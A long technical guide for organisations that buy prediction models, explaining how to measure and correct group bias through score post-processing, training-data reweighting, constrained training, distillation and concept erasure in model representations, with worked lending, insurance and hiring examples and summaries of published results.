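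The buyer also has to check which group a correction favours. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods on the college's data, and two of them treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. That group was international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often than for domestic students. One of the methods relabelled uncertain cases in favour of international students and widened the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 21. When the researchers favoured domestic students instead, the gap narrowed to under 9 points, but the model missed more of the domestic students who went on to fail.

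None of the six methods was much use for the smallest groups. The college recorded 154 students as unknown gender, a category that combined non-binary students with missing data, and 42 of them were in the test set. Three of the methods appeared to raise this group's TPR from 0.667 to 0.722, but that is a change from 12 to 13 students out of 18.

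## Correcting scores when the group is unknown at decision time

Many buyers can collect group labels for a reference set but can't ask every new applicant for their group, or can't lawfully act on the answer. These buyers can still use the labels to fit a correction that needs only a new applicant's score and permitted inputs, X. Unlike averaging, this correction can also change the scores of a model that never took the sensitive attribute as an input.

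### The most accurate rule without labels

Let p(x) be the chance that an applicant with inputs x has a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. Accepting that applicant is correct with probability p(x) and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p(x), so accepting instead of refusing adds 2p(x) − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. A lender that cares only about accuracy accepts whenever 2p(x) − 1 is positive.

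Each acceptance also changes the gap in selection rates between groups a and b. By Bayes' rule, a's selection rate is the average over all applicants of the decision (1 or 0) times P(a|x)/P(a), and the same holds for b. So accepting someone with inputs x moves the gap in a's favour in proportion to

w(x) = P(a|x)/P(a) − P(b|x)/P(b)

If the inputs make membership of b more likely than usual, w(x) is negative and the acceptance narrows the gap. Put a price t on each unit of gap, and the best rule is to accept when

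2p(x) − 1 > t × w(x)

At t = 0 this is the original rule. If a is the favoured group, the buyer raises t until the gap is within its tolerance. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, prove that no other rule based on x is more accurate for the same tolerance, as long as there are no ties. If there are ties, a lottery has to decide them. They credit Menon and Williamson with the result for demographic parity and equal opportunity, and extend it to equalized odds.

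Suppose the lender's applicants live in two districts. At every score, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south. Once the lender knows an applicant's score, the district does not help predict repayment.

| Score and district | Group A | Group B | 2p − 1 | w | Decision changes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, north | 320 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.24 | t passes 0.49 |
| High, south | 80 | 80 | 0.6 | −0.75 | Never |
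| Middle, north | 240 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | Never |
| Middle, south | 60 | 120 | 0 | −1.50 | t passes 0 |
| Low, north | 240 | 50 | −0.8 | 0.72 | Never |
| Low, south | 60 | 200 | −0.8 | −1.96 | t passes 0.41 |

At any small positive t, the lender accepts the middle scorers in the south. The selection rates become 46% and 44%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 2 with no loss of accuracy. To close the last 2 points, the lender has to accept about 15 of the 260 low scorers in the south at random, which lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

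The buyer needs two models. The purchased model supplies p(x), if its scores are calibrated, and the buyer fits a second model on the reference set to estimate P(a|x). The buyer then tries each possible t on held-out labelled cases and keeps the one that gives the most accurate decisions within the tolerance. For equal opportunity, w(x) covers only qualified people, so the second model has to predict group and outcome together. Equalized odds needs two parameters like t, one for each error rate.

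Chen and colleagues got their clearest results on photographs of celebrities. When a model predicted whether people had a big nose, its error rates for men and women differed by up to 44.9 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the rule cut this to 4.3 on new photographs, and accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.3%. But sex is usually easy to infer from a face, and in a related test their classifier identified it correctly about 97% of the time. On COMPAS, with nine inputs and 1,056 cases for choosing t, accuracy fell much further and the gaps on new cases missed their targets. A method that used each defendant's recorded race did better on that dataset.

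### Guessing the group or using the label

The rule doesn't need anyone's group label because it estimates the group from the other inputs. In the lending example, the district has no bearing on repayment and matters only because it reveals the group. If the inputs revealed the group perfectly, the rule would become a separate cutoff for each group, as Chen and colleagues point out. The weight w(x) would be zero for everyone if the inputs revealed nothing about the group, but then there would be no gap to close.

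The guess is wrong for people who are unlike most of their group. The lender still refuses 30 members of B who have middle scores and live in the north, but lends to 60 members of A with the same score because they live in the south. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, guessing also cuts the lender's profit from 200 units to 110 and leaves a 2-point gap. With group labels, the lender could close the whole gap and still earn 150.

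Where the law allows either, using the label is therefore better than guessing it. It directs the help to the people it is meant for and makes the preference visible. The argument for guessing is mainly legal, because two people with the same inputs get the same decision and changing someone's label changes nothing. That protection may be weak if a court looks at why the buyer chose the formula. An employer in Illinois that used postcodes this way would also have to consider the state's ban on using them as proxies. In the EU, a buyer that estimates each applicant's ethnicity may be creating the data it was trying not to hold.

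Corrections that never calculate a group probability have the same problem. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) reject inferring people's groups at decision time on ethical grounds and instead add a learned correction to the score. Yet they expect this correction to correlate with the sensitive attribute. It has to, because a correction with the same average in both groups would leave the gap in average scores unchanged. On census data, the correction also varies with marital status and family relationship. They explain that these inputs help predict income, but the relationship field also distinguishes husbands from wives.

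### Adding a correction to the score

FRAPPÉ leaves the purchased model alone and fits a small function T(x), often a linear one:

corrected score = purchased score + T(x)

For yes-or-no predictions, the addition happens on the logit scale. The buyer chooses T to minimise

average distance between corrected and purchased scores + λ × fairness penalty

The buyer can calculate the distance without outcomes or group labels, so it can use every case it has. The penalty requires group labels, and also outcomes if it concerns error rates. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. None of this depends on how the vendor built the model, so a buyer could correct a closed language model's scores in the same way.

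Averaging could not help the car insurer whose vendor trained its model without S. That model gives low-mileage drivers a score of 0.12 and high-mileage drivers 0.28, and the average scores of the two groups defined by S differ by 0.096. If the distance is the squared change in score, the penalty is the squared gap between the group averages, and T depends only on mileage, the best correction divides the difference between the two scores by 1 + 1.44λ. At λ = 1, the scores become 0.167 and 0.233, and the gap falls to 0.039. As with towerDebias at a large k, the gap narrows only because mileage counts for less.

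Ţifrea and colleagues prove that for linear and logistic regression, the best corrected model is the one the vendor would get by retraining with the penalty. For other models they rely on experiments. With random forests, FRAPPÉ reduced the average gap in error rates by up to 53% on the Adult census data and 37% on COMPAS, compared with a strong earlier method that uses the group label at decision time. It increased prediction error by no more than 2%. It also performed better than retraining when only a small part of the data had group labels, as is usual for a buyer.

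The "fairness adjuster" has nearly the same objective. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, use an adversary as the penalty: a second model tries to predict people's groups from the corrected scores, and the adjuster learns to make it fail. For demographic parity, the fitting uses scores, inputs and group labels but no outcomes, so a lender could fit it on all its applicants, including those it refused. They tested it with XGBoost models:

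| Data | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio of favourable rates before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | 70.6% | 69.8% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Adult census | Sex | 80.4% | 78.0% | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| COMPAS | Race | 66.3% | 65.8% | 0.70 | 1.01 |

Retraining with the same kind of adversary gave almost identical figures. Eberhard and colleagues call the result equalized odds, but a ratio of favourable rates measures demographic parity.

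Only the COMPAS result is impressive. In the German data, 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks, so a lender that accepted everyone would be right 70% of the time and have a perfect ratio. The corrected model does no better than that. On the Adult data, the uncorrected model predicted a high income for almost no women. About 76% of people in that data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be nearly as accurate as the corrected model. A buyer testing any of these corrections should compare it with giving everyone the same answer.

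### Bending the score region by region

Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, bend the purchased score u instead of adding to it:

corrected score = u^α / (u^α + (1 − u)^α)

With α = 1 the score stays the same. An α of 2 raises a score of 0.8 to 0.94, an α of 0.5 lowers it to 0.67, and an α of −1 reverses it to 0.2. A decision tree sets α, so α can be different for, say, part-time workers under 30.

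To build the tree, the buyer needs scores, outcomes and group labels for its reference set. The algorithm repeatedly takes the region with the most cases and looks for the split that best separates cases whose scores match the outcomes from cases whose scores don't. It then gives each region a high α if confident scores in that region are usually correct, a low α if they are unreliable, and a negative α if they are usually wrong. To help the group that the model serves worst, the buyer runs the algorithm on that group's cases. The result is a short list of regions and their α values that an auditor can read.

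In a toy hiring example, every applicant has a 70% chance of being a good hire, but the model's scores depend on age and on an irrelevant input. The tree cuts the log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) for the worst-served age group from 1.09 to 0.62, close to the minimum of 0.61. However, the recommended starting tree splits on the sensitive attribute so that improving one group's scores can't harm another's. A buyer who doesn't know which group new applicants belong to has to leave out that split and so loses that protection.

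*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) presents Ratio-Based Model Debiasing (RBMD), which uses the same transformation, since raising the odds to the power α multiplies the logit by α. RBMD replaces the tree with a small neural network that outputs a multiplier r(x) for each person. The network's training objective combines prediction error, an adversary that tries to recover the group, and a penalty on (r(x) − 1)², which discourages unnecessary changes. Several of the researchers work at the insurer AXA, and the method is intended for companies whose experts have already checked and approved a model's predictions.

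The RBMD experiments corrected a logistic regression on law school and COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute. Among methods with similar accuracy and parity, RBMD consistently changed the fewest decisions. Simple decision trees could also describe whose decisions it changed. Methods that used race at decision time offered better combinations of accuracy and parity, at least on COMPAS.

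Both methods multiply a score's logit, and a positive multiplier never moves a score across 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.5, the correction can therefore change a decision only if the multiplier is negative, which reverses the score. This is true even for a borderline applicant whom a small addition to the logit would have moved across the cutoff. Soen and colleagues guarantee that corrected scores stay close to the originals, but in their example the multiplier α lies between 2/3 and 4/3, so no decision at that cutoff would change. The problem is smaller for a lender with a cutoff of 0.8, since a positive α can move scores across it.

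### Blending in a simpler model

*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) takes a weighted average of the purchased model and a much simpler one. The simple model uses the fewest permitted inputs that keep its own gap within a set tolerance. On the Adult data it uses only years of education, and on COMPAS only the severity of the charge. The weight can be the same for everyone or depend on the applicant's inputs, and the buyer fits it with FRAPPÉ's objective.

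With a fixed weight, if average scores differ between groups by 20 points in the purchased model and by 2 in the simple one, an equal blend has a gap of 11. The blended score always lies between the two models' scores, so a probability can't exceed 1. That also makes the method suitable for predicting how long something will last, such as a patient's survival, where adding a correction can produce impossible curves.

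Zhao and Ng compared blending with FRAPPÉ on six classification and regression datasets, and neither won consistently. Blending did best on COMPAS with sex as the only sensitive attribute. In one COMPAS test with a larger neural network, it reached 65.0% accuracy against FRAPPÉ's 60.2%, with smaller gaps, although the margins of error on the two accuracies overlap. On Adult, the ranking depended on the model and on how much accuracy the user would give up. Zhao and Ng also compared blending with older methods, and counted a win if any setting they tried beat the older method on the test data. A buyer has to choose one setting before seeing new applicants, so it should expect fewer wins.

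### Searching for regions where the model errs

Multiaccuracy boosting, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2018, corrects errors without aiming for parity. The buyer needs scores and outcomes, and can do without group labels altogether. In a simplified version, it works like this:

1. Calculate each person's error, y − score, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.
2. Fit a simple model h(x), with values between −1 and 1, to predict the errors from the inputs.
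3. On held-out cases, calculate c, the average of h(x) × error.
4. If c is larger than a tolerance such as 0.05, add c × h(x) to every score and start again. Otherwise stop.

Each round lowers the average squared error by at least c², so the process has to end. The lender's score starts with an error of 0.16, which allows at most 64 rounds at that tolerance. When the search stops, it can no longer find a region, such as older applicants in rural areas, where the scores are clearly too high or too low on average. A flexible enough h(x) can find such a region even if nobody named the group.

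The method suits a model that is less accurate for some people, perhaps because the vendor had little data on them. It would not change the lender's 20-point gap, because that score is already right on average in both groups. It also needs outcome data, which lenders lack for the people they refuse. But because its purpose is accuracy, it should be easier to defend in court than a correction meant to change the balance between groups.

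### Numerical predictions and unlabelled cases

For a premium or a salary estimate, demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, achieve this approximately by restricting predictions to a grid of values, such as premiums in steps of $10. Each value v gets a rating for each customer:

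rating = adjustment for v, given the customer's group probabilities − (original prediction − v)²

The algorithm then draws a premium at random, and premiums with higher ratings are much more likely to be drawn. If too many customers who probably belong to group a are getting $500, the algorithm lowers the $500 adjustment for people like them. Because the draw is random, two identical customers can get different premiums.

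The buyer first needs a model of the outcome, which can be the purchased one, and a group predictor fitted on labelled cases. The buyer can then fit the adjustments one customer at a time, using customers whose outcome and group are both unknown. In tests on law students' grades and local crime rates, the method matched or beat an established method that trains a new model. Going through the same unlabelled cases several times improved the results.

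Zhao and Ng also tried their blend on students' grades. With a random forest, it reduced a measure of the difference between men's and women's predicted grades from about 0.027 to 0.01, with a modest increase in error. On insurance charges, the blend helped only when the original model was a neural network and the weight varied by customer, and FRAPPÉ had little effect with either kind of model.

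### When the group predictor is wrong

If the buyer fits the correction on unlabelled cases, mistakes in the group predictor carry through to the gap. Chzhen and colleagues prove that

remaining unfairness above tolerance ≤ optimiser error + √( average of Σ_s (error in P(s|x) / P(s))² )

The optimiser error shrinks as the algorithm processes more cases, but the second term doesn't. The second term is divided by P(s), the group's share of the population, which makes mistakes about small groups far more serious. If every estimated probability is off by 5 points, the second term is 0.14 for two groups of equal size, but 0.50 if one group makes up only a tenth of the population. These are worst-case limits, and the actual unfairness may be much smaller.

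The lender would face the same problem if it relied on outdated data about where its applicants live. If only 60% of group B now live in the south, but the predictor is still based on 80%, accepting the middle scorers in the south raises B's selection rate to 38% instead of 44%, and the gap is 8 points instead of the 2 the lender expects.

The lender could detect the error using a set of recent cases with group labels, then raise t until the true gap closed. It would then accept about 70 low scorers in the south instead of 15, and accuracy would fall by 3.7 points instead of 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the buyer chooses t on labelled cases, a poor group predictor lowers accuracy, while the excess gap depends only on the number of labelled cases. When they added moderate random noise to both models' probabilities, the gaps stayed near their targets and accuracy mostly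 fell by less than a point. The group labels should come from the applicants themselves, since labels inferred by the same predictor would repeat its errors.

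## What the training data adds

The corrections described so far can work with only the buyer's own cases. Some vendors also hand over the model's training data, which lets the buyer look for the source of a bias instead of only measuring it. The buyer may also be able to use the data to train its own model.

### Finding where the bias comes from

The simplest check is to compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the buyer's own applicants. A shortfall matters less than people often assume. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models on seven public datasets after removing some or all of the disadvantaged group, then tested them on data that still included it. Even removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in true positive rates in only two of eight tests.

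Biased outcome records did far more damage. In separate tests, Ceccon and colleagues changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. The table below shows five of the eight tests, with gaps in percentage points. The second column gives the AUC of a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other inputs. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

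| Data and sensitive attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Original gap | Group removed | 20% of good outcomes changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| US census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

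Bad outcome records widened the gap between groups most where the other inputs revealed a person's group. When those inputs are only weakly related to group, the model can't distinguish the people whose records are bad, so it scores everyone lower. A buyer should therefore check the outcome records before asking the vendor to add more people from a neglected group.

To look for biased records, Ceccon and colleagues train a model on part of the data and test how well it separates good outcomes from bad ones in the rest. Write AUC(A, B) for the chance that a qualified person from A scores higher than an unqualified person from B, counting ties as half. If A is the advantaged group, their measure is

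SD = ½ × [AUC(A, A) − AUC(B, B) + AUC(A, B) − AUC(B, A)]

Wrong records raise SD by making the disadvantaged group harder to separate, but real differences between groups can raise it too. In the lender's table of 1,500 people, SD is ½ × (0.81 − 0.82 + 0.89 − 0.73), or about 0.07, even if every record is accurate, because B's scores are lower overall. Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for a worrying value, and on COMPAS the measure barely moved when they corrupted the records. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) similarly reports that audits of image labels become less sensitive once the model has learned the systematic error.

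A second record of the outcome is better evidence. An employer could compare supervisors' ratings with sales figures, for example. If the ratings show a large gap between groups and the sales figures don't, the vendor probably trained its model on the wrong outcome.

To find proxies, the buyer trains a model to predict the protected attribute, S, from the permitted inputs and calculates its AUC on held-out rows. It then removes the input most strongly correlated with S and repeats the test to see which inputs carry the information. Mervič (2023), in *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, found that the other inputs in the Adult data predict sex very accurately, and that deleting the protected attribute before training hardly changed the results. When Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxy, the gaps by marital status in the Adult data shrank sharply, but the gaps by race in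 the employment data, where proxies are weak, barely changed.

### Why training rows make a poor reference set

The buyer can also run the training rows through the purchased model and use the results as a much larger reference set. But a flexible model can overfit these rows so much that its errors on them nearly disappear, along with the gaps between groups.

Suppose the vendor gives the lender 1,500 training rows with the same mix of people as the lender's applicants, and the model has nearly memorised those rows.

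| Cases | Qualified people in A with high scores | Qualified people in B with high scores | Gap | Share of B's middle band to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 475 of 500 (95%) | 171 of 180 (95%) | 0 points | None |
| New applicants | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80 of 180 (44%) | 20 points | 47% |

A lender that fits an equal opportunity correction on the training rows finds nothing to correct, and its new applicants still face a 20-point gap. Splitting the training rows in two doesn't help, because the model learned from both halves.

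The remedy is to use cases the model was not trained on. Vendors usually hold some rows back for testing, and the buyer should ask which ones. Without those rows, the buyer needs fresh cases from its own trial period. If the model is much more accurate on the training rows than on fresh cases, the buyer should not fit cutoffs on the training rows. The problem is milder for towerDebias, which averages each score with those of similar people. It doesn't affect models that the buyer fits without the vendor's scores, such as a group predictor, as long as the buyer holds back some rows to test them.

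### Reweighting the data

If the training data include outcomes, the buyer can train a replacement. Reweighting makes some rows count more than others, so that group and outcome become unrelated in the weighted data. Each row gets the weight

P(S=s) × P(Y=y) / P(S=s, Y=y)

In the lender's table, a third of the people belong to B and 45.3% of everyone is qualified. If group and qualification were unrelated, B would have about 227 qualified people instead of 180, so each qualified person in B gets a weight of 1.26. Unqualified people in B get 0.85. In A, the weights are 0.91 for qualified people and 1.09 for unqualified ones. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 45.3%.

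*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a logistic regression takes the group label as an input, reweighting moves each group's scores toward the overall base rate. A score of 0.5 would become 0.45 in A and 0.60 in B. A lender with a cutoff just above 0.5 would then accept B's middle band, which would raise B's selection rate to 50% and leave A's at 40%. Reweighting would thus reverse the gap by raising or lowering people's scores based on their group, which brings legal risk.

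The smaller group's scores move further because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's own rate, and this can hurt a minority. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a medical condition that affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in parity. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer that checked only accuracy and parity would have concluded that the reweighting had worked.

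If doctors had failed to record many of the minority's cases, the group would appear to have a low rate. Reweighting would then raise its scores, which might partly correct the error. The buyer therefore has to investigate the records before reweighting them. The benefits may also be small. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighting improved fairness in most simulated cases, but not by much.

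### Removing S from the inputs

Another way to prepare the data is to remove from each input the part that S predicts. The buyer regresses X on S and keeps the residual:

U = X − (the value of X predicted from S)

It then trains the new model on U. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) attributes this step to Komiyama and colleagues. U is always uncorrelated with S, but a model could still find other traces of S in it. Matloff and Mittal add the assumption that the inputs and S follow a joint normal distribution, which makes U independent of S. Age might come close to meeting this condition, but a group label can't because it takes only a few values. With group labels, U is each person's distance from their group's average, and it is independent of S only if the inputs are spread around that average in the same way in every group.

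The car insurer's data do not meet this condition. With low mileage coded as 0 and high mileage as 1, the average is 0.2 in group a and 0.8 in group b.

| | a, low | a, high | b, low | b, high | Mean, a | Mean, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Residual mileage | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear model's prediction | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
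| Decision tree's prediction | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The linear model closes the gap, but it charges a low-mileage driver in group b less than one in group a, although group b's risk is higher. The tree undoes the correction because each of the four residuals identifies a driver's group exactly. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a model more powerful than the one that cleaned the data may recover the sensitive attribute.

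*Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) replaces the linear regression with more flexible models. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) goes further and adjusts the whole distribution of each input. For example, someone at the 70th percentile of their racial group for prior arrests gets the value at the 70th percentile of the whole population. Inputs adjusted separately can still reveal race in combination, so each adjustment also accounts for the inputs already adjusted. On criminal records from Broward County, models trained on the adjusted inputs gave nearly identical distributions of predicted risk for every race, with a slight loss of accuracy.

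Both methods need each new applicant's group label. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) substitutes an estimated label when the true one is missing, which brings back the problems of guessing group membership. An American employer that adjusted test scores this way could also breach the 1991 ban, even if it used the adjusted scores only as inputs to another model.

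### Training under a fairness constraint

The buyer can instead leave the data alone and change what the training process aims for:

minimise prediction error + λ × gap between groups

As before, λ sets how much fairness counts, though some versions set a maximum gap instead. The buyer needs group labels for training but not for scoring new applicants. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 code repositories that use fairness software and found that the most common corrections were methods applied during training, typically constraints like these.

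Overfitting affects these methods too, because a model that has memorised its training rows meets the constraint on those rows without treating new applicants any more equally. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for three models trained under constraints with Fairlearn, a popular toolkit. All three classified every training row correctly, so they had no gap in true positive rates between groups on the training data. On test data, the gaps were 8.8, 7.5 and 11.8 percentage points. Choosing a separate cutoff for each group on held-out rows reduced them to 1.1, 3.3 and 2.9 points.

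Simpler constraints on small datasets fail in the same way, but less severely. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on the COMPAS data and found that the predictions looked fairer on the training rows than on new ones, especially when there were few training rows. Some fairness methods doubled this discrepancy compared with ordinary training. Scarce group labels make the problem worse. When Ţifrea and colleagues kept group labels for only 0.1% of the Adult training data, the gap in false positive rates vanished on the training rows but kept growing on the test data. A buyer should choose λ on labelled rows held out of training, and keep a separate set for the final test.

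### Learning from outcomes or from the vendor's scores

A buyer without outcome data might train a replacement model to reproduce the vendor's scores, a technique called distillation. The copy tends to inherit the original's errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves that for one class of models, a copy's error can stay above a fixed level however much data it learns from. The paper's alternative uses real outcomes to estimate and correct the copy's errors, but it involves repeatedly refitting the original type of model, which a buyer can't do with a black box.

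Copying can also change the bias in ways that are hard to predict. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), copies built from decision trees had slightly smaller gaps than the originals on average. Neural network copies reduced the gap in selection rates by 3.4 percentage points but often widened the gap in error rates, by 4.1 points on average. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that a copy of a partly corrected model may amplify the bias that remains.

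A copy is more useful for diagnosis. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained two transparent models on the same COMPAS data, one to copy the vendor's scores and one to predict actual reoffending. Unlike COMPAS, both models took race as an input, so that any racial difference between them would show. The two agreed closely on the effect of prior offences, but the copy rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. Some of the difference may come from inputs missing from the data. To test for these, they checked whether the two models made their largest errors on the same people, and found a weak but clear correlation.

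The licence may forbid copying. Advantage Credit's *T&C Appendix* (2026), a contract for lenders, bars clients from using credit scores for "model development or model calibration" and from reverse engineering them. Agility Credit's *VantageScore requirements* contain similar restrictions. Freddie Mac's *Terms of Use*, which bind investors and data vendors that receive FICO scores, also prohibit building a competing model and using the scores to validate or benchmark one. A ban on calibration might cover a correction fitted to the vendor's scores, so the buyer should get written permission before fitting one. Training on real outcomes avoids using the scores, but the buyer still has to check the training data's licence.

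### When the buyer still needs the purchased model

A buyer that can train on reliable outcomes should test its replacement and the purchased model on the same new cases. In criminal justice, the purchased model may add little accuracy. Johndrow and Lum report that seven adjusted variables, mostly about criminal history, predicted re-arrest about as well as proprietary tools that also use psychological questionnaires. When Tan and colleagues tried to copy COMPAS scores, their typical error was at least 2 points on the 10-point scale, probably because they lacked some of the model's inputs. If so, the missing inputs seem to add little accuracy.

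The purchased model is harder to replace when the vendor has information the buyer can't get. For example, a credit bureau has repayment records from many lenders, not just the one buying its model. The vendor may also keep updating its model with new data, while a replacement trained on one delivery of old records will gradually become outdated. In the EU, a buyer that builds its own high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so even an equally accurate replacement could cost more than the licence.

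## What access to the weights adds

A buyer that holds the model file can change the model itself and see what it computes between input and score. In a logistic regression, the buyer can read from the weights how much the model adds to the score for being male. A neural network has no single weight that shows this. It passes the inputs through a series of layers, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, called the internal representation. The last layer usually multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, as a logistic regression does. The methods below are for networks of this kind. In the EU, editing the weights may make the buyer the model's provider.

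### Changing only the last layer

The smallest change is to refit only the last layer. The buyer runs its labelled cases through the network, records the internal representation of each, and fits a new logistic regression to these representations. It weights the cases so that every combination of group and outcome counts equally. As with reweighted training data, this makes group and outcome unrelated, so a number in the representation that only indicates a person's sex no longer gets a weight.

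ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights, but a yes-or-no last layer has only 513, so a few thousand cases may be enough to refit that layer. The new scores suit a population in which half of each group is qualified, so the buyer has to recalibrate them or choose a new cutoff. Refitting also can't separate skill from sex if the earlier layers have mixed the two into the same numbers.

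Fair-FLIP, which Szandala and colleagues introduced in 2025, reweights the last layer without refitting it. They designed it for deepfake detectors, which judge whether a face in an image is real. As Brown and Russell (2026) explain in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, the method uses a small labelled set to measure how much each number in the representation varies between groups. It scales this variation, σ̂, and changes the number's weight w to

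new w = w × (1 + α − σ̂)

With α = 0.5, a number that doesn't vary between groups counts 50% more than before, and one with σ̂ = 1 counts for half its previous amount.

Brown and Russell tested Fair-FLIP on two detectors and 14 groups defined by sex and ethnicity. They added the largest gap in true positive rates between any two groups to the largest gap in false positive rates. Fair-FLIP lowered this total from 21.6 to 20.6 percentage points for one detector and from 20.7 to 19.4 for the other, and accuracy hardly changed. On fakes made with a technique absent from the training data, the total rose from 58 to 65 points for one detector and fell from 107 to 102 for the other.

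Their own method doesn't need the weights. A small second network takes the detector's logit and a description of the face from a face recognition model, and returns a corrected logit. On the original test data, it brought the total to 20.3 points for both detectors and raised accuracy from 92.9% to 95.8% for one and from 94.9% to 95.6% for the other. Access to the last layer therefore gave no clear advantage over a good correction of the outputs. All these gaps are approximate, because the labels for sex and ethnicity were another classifier's predictions.

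Other recent work on detectors changes more than the last layer. *FairReL* (2026) freezes most of the network's weights and trains the small remainder using group labels. *FYC* (2026) points out that earlier methods that build fairness into the training loss can't correct a finished model without training it further.

### Erasing a linear direction

If S can be predicted from the internal representation x, the buyer can insert a step that removes this information before the representation reaches the last layer. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights w. If S is coded as 0 or 1, the covariance of that sum with S is w·σ, where σ lists the covariance of each number in x with S. This covariance is zero for every choice of w only if every entry in σ is zero, which happens exactly when both groups have the same average representation.

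To get there, the buyer first fits a linear regression that predicts S from x, and calls the prediction ŝ. It then subtracts from each number in x the part that ŝ explains:

r(x) = x − σ × (ŝ − average ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In a least-squares regression, the covariance of ŝ with S equals the variance of ŝ, so the covariance of r(x) with S is σ − σ × Var(ŝ)/Var(ŝ), which is zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no other linear edit brings this covariance to zero with a smaller average squared change, and gives the formula for any number of groups. The edit moves every representation along the single direction σ. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) also found that removing one dimension was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers.

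The residual method subtracts what S itself predicts, so it needs every new applicant's label. Here the buyer calculates ŝ from the representation and needs labels only to fit the edit. The hiring tests of language models discussed below also use linear edits like this one.

After the edit, a linear classifier trained in a standard way, such as a logistic regression, can't predict S any better than by giving everyone the same answer. Every weighted sum of the representation also has the same average in both groups. But the edit doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, and it doesn't stop a nonlinear classifier. Suppose a network that screens CVs has only two numbers in its representation, and half the applicants are men:

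| | Half of the men | The other men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| After erasure | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

Before the edit, the second number shows each applicant's sex. Afterwards, both sexes average (2, 0), and a logistic regression would give every applicant a 50% chance of being a woman. But a decision tree could still pick out every woman by checking whether the first number is between 1.5 and 2.5. And if the last layer accepts everyone whose first number is above 2.5, it accepts half the men and none of the women.

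*LEACE* includes a test on short biographies. The researchers erased gender from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. A buyer that erases S and then refits the last layer could likewise lose about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

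In a deep network, later layers might also recover what an edit to an early layer had hidden. *LEACE* proposes erasing S at every layer in turn, fitting each edit on the output of the layers already edited. Its tests of this procedure removed grammatical information, so they are weak evidence that it would remove information about race or sex.

### Hiding the attribute from nonlinear classifiers

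Stronger erasure is possible, but its guarantees are weaker. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), an edit that prevented one type of nonlinear classifier from detecting gender did not prevent others from doing so. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti found that classifiers could partly recover the attribute even after erasure by methods that retrain the language model itself.

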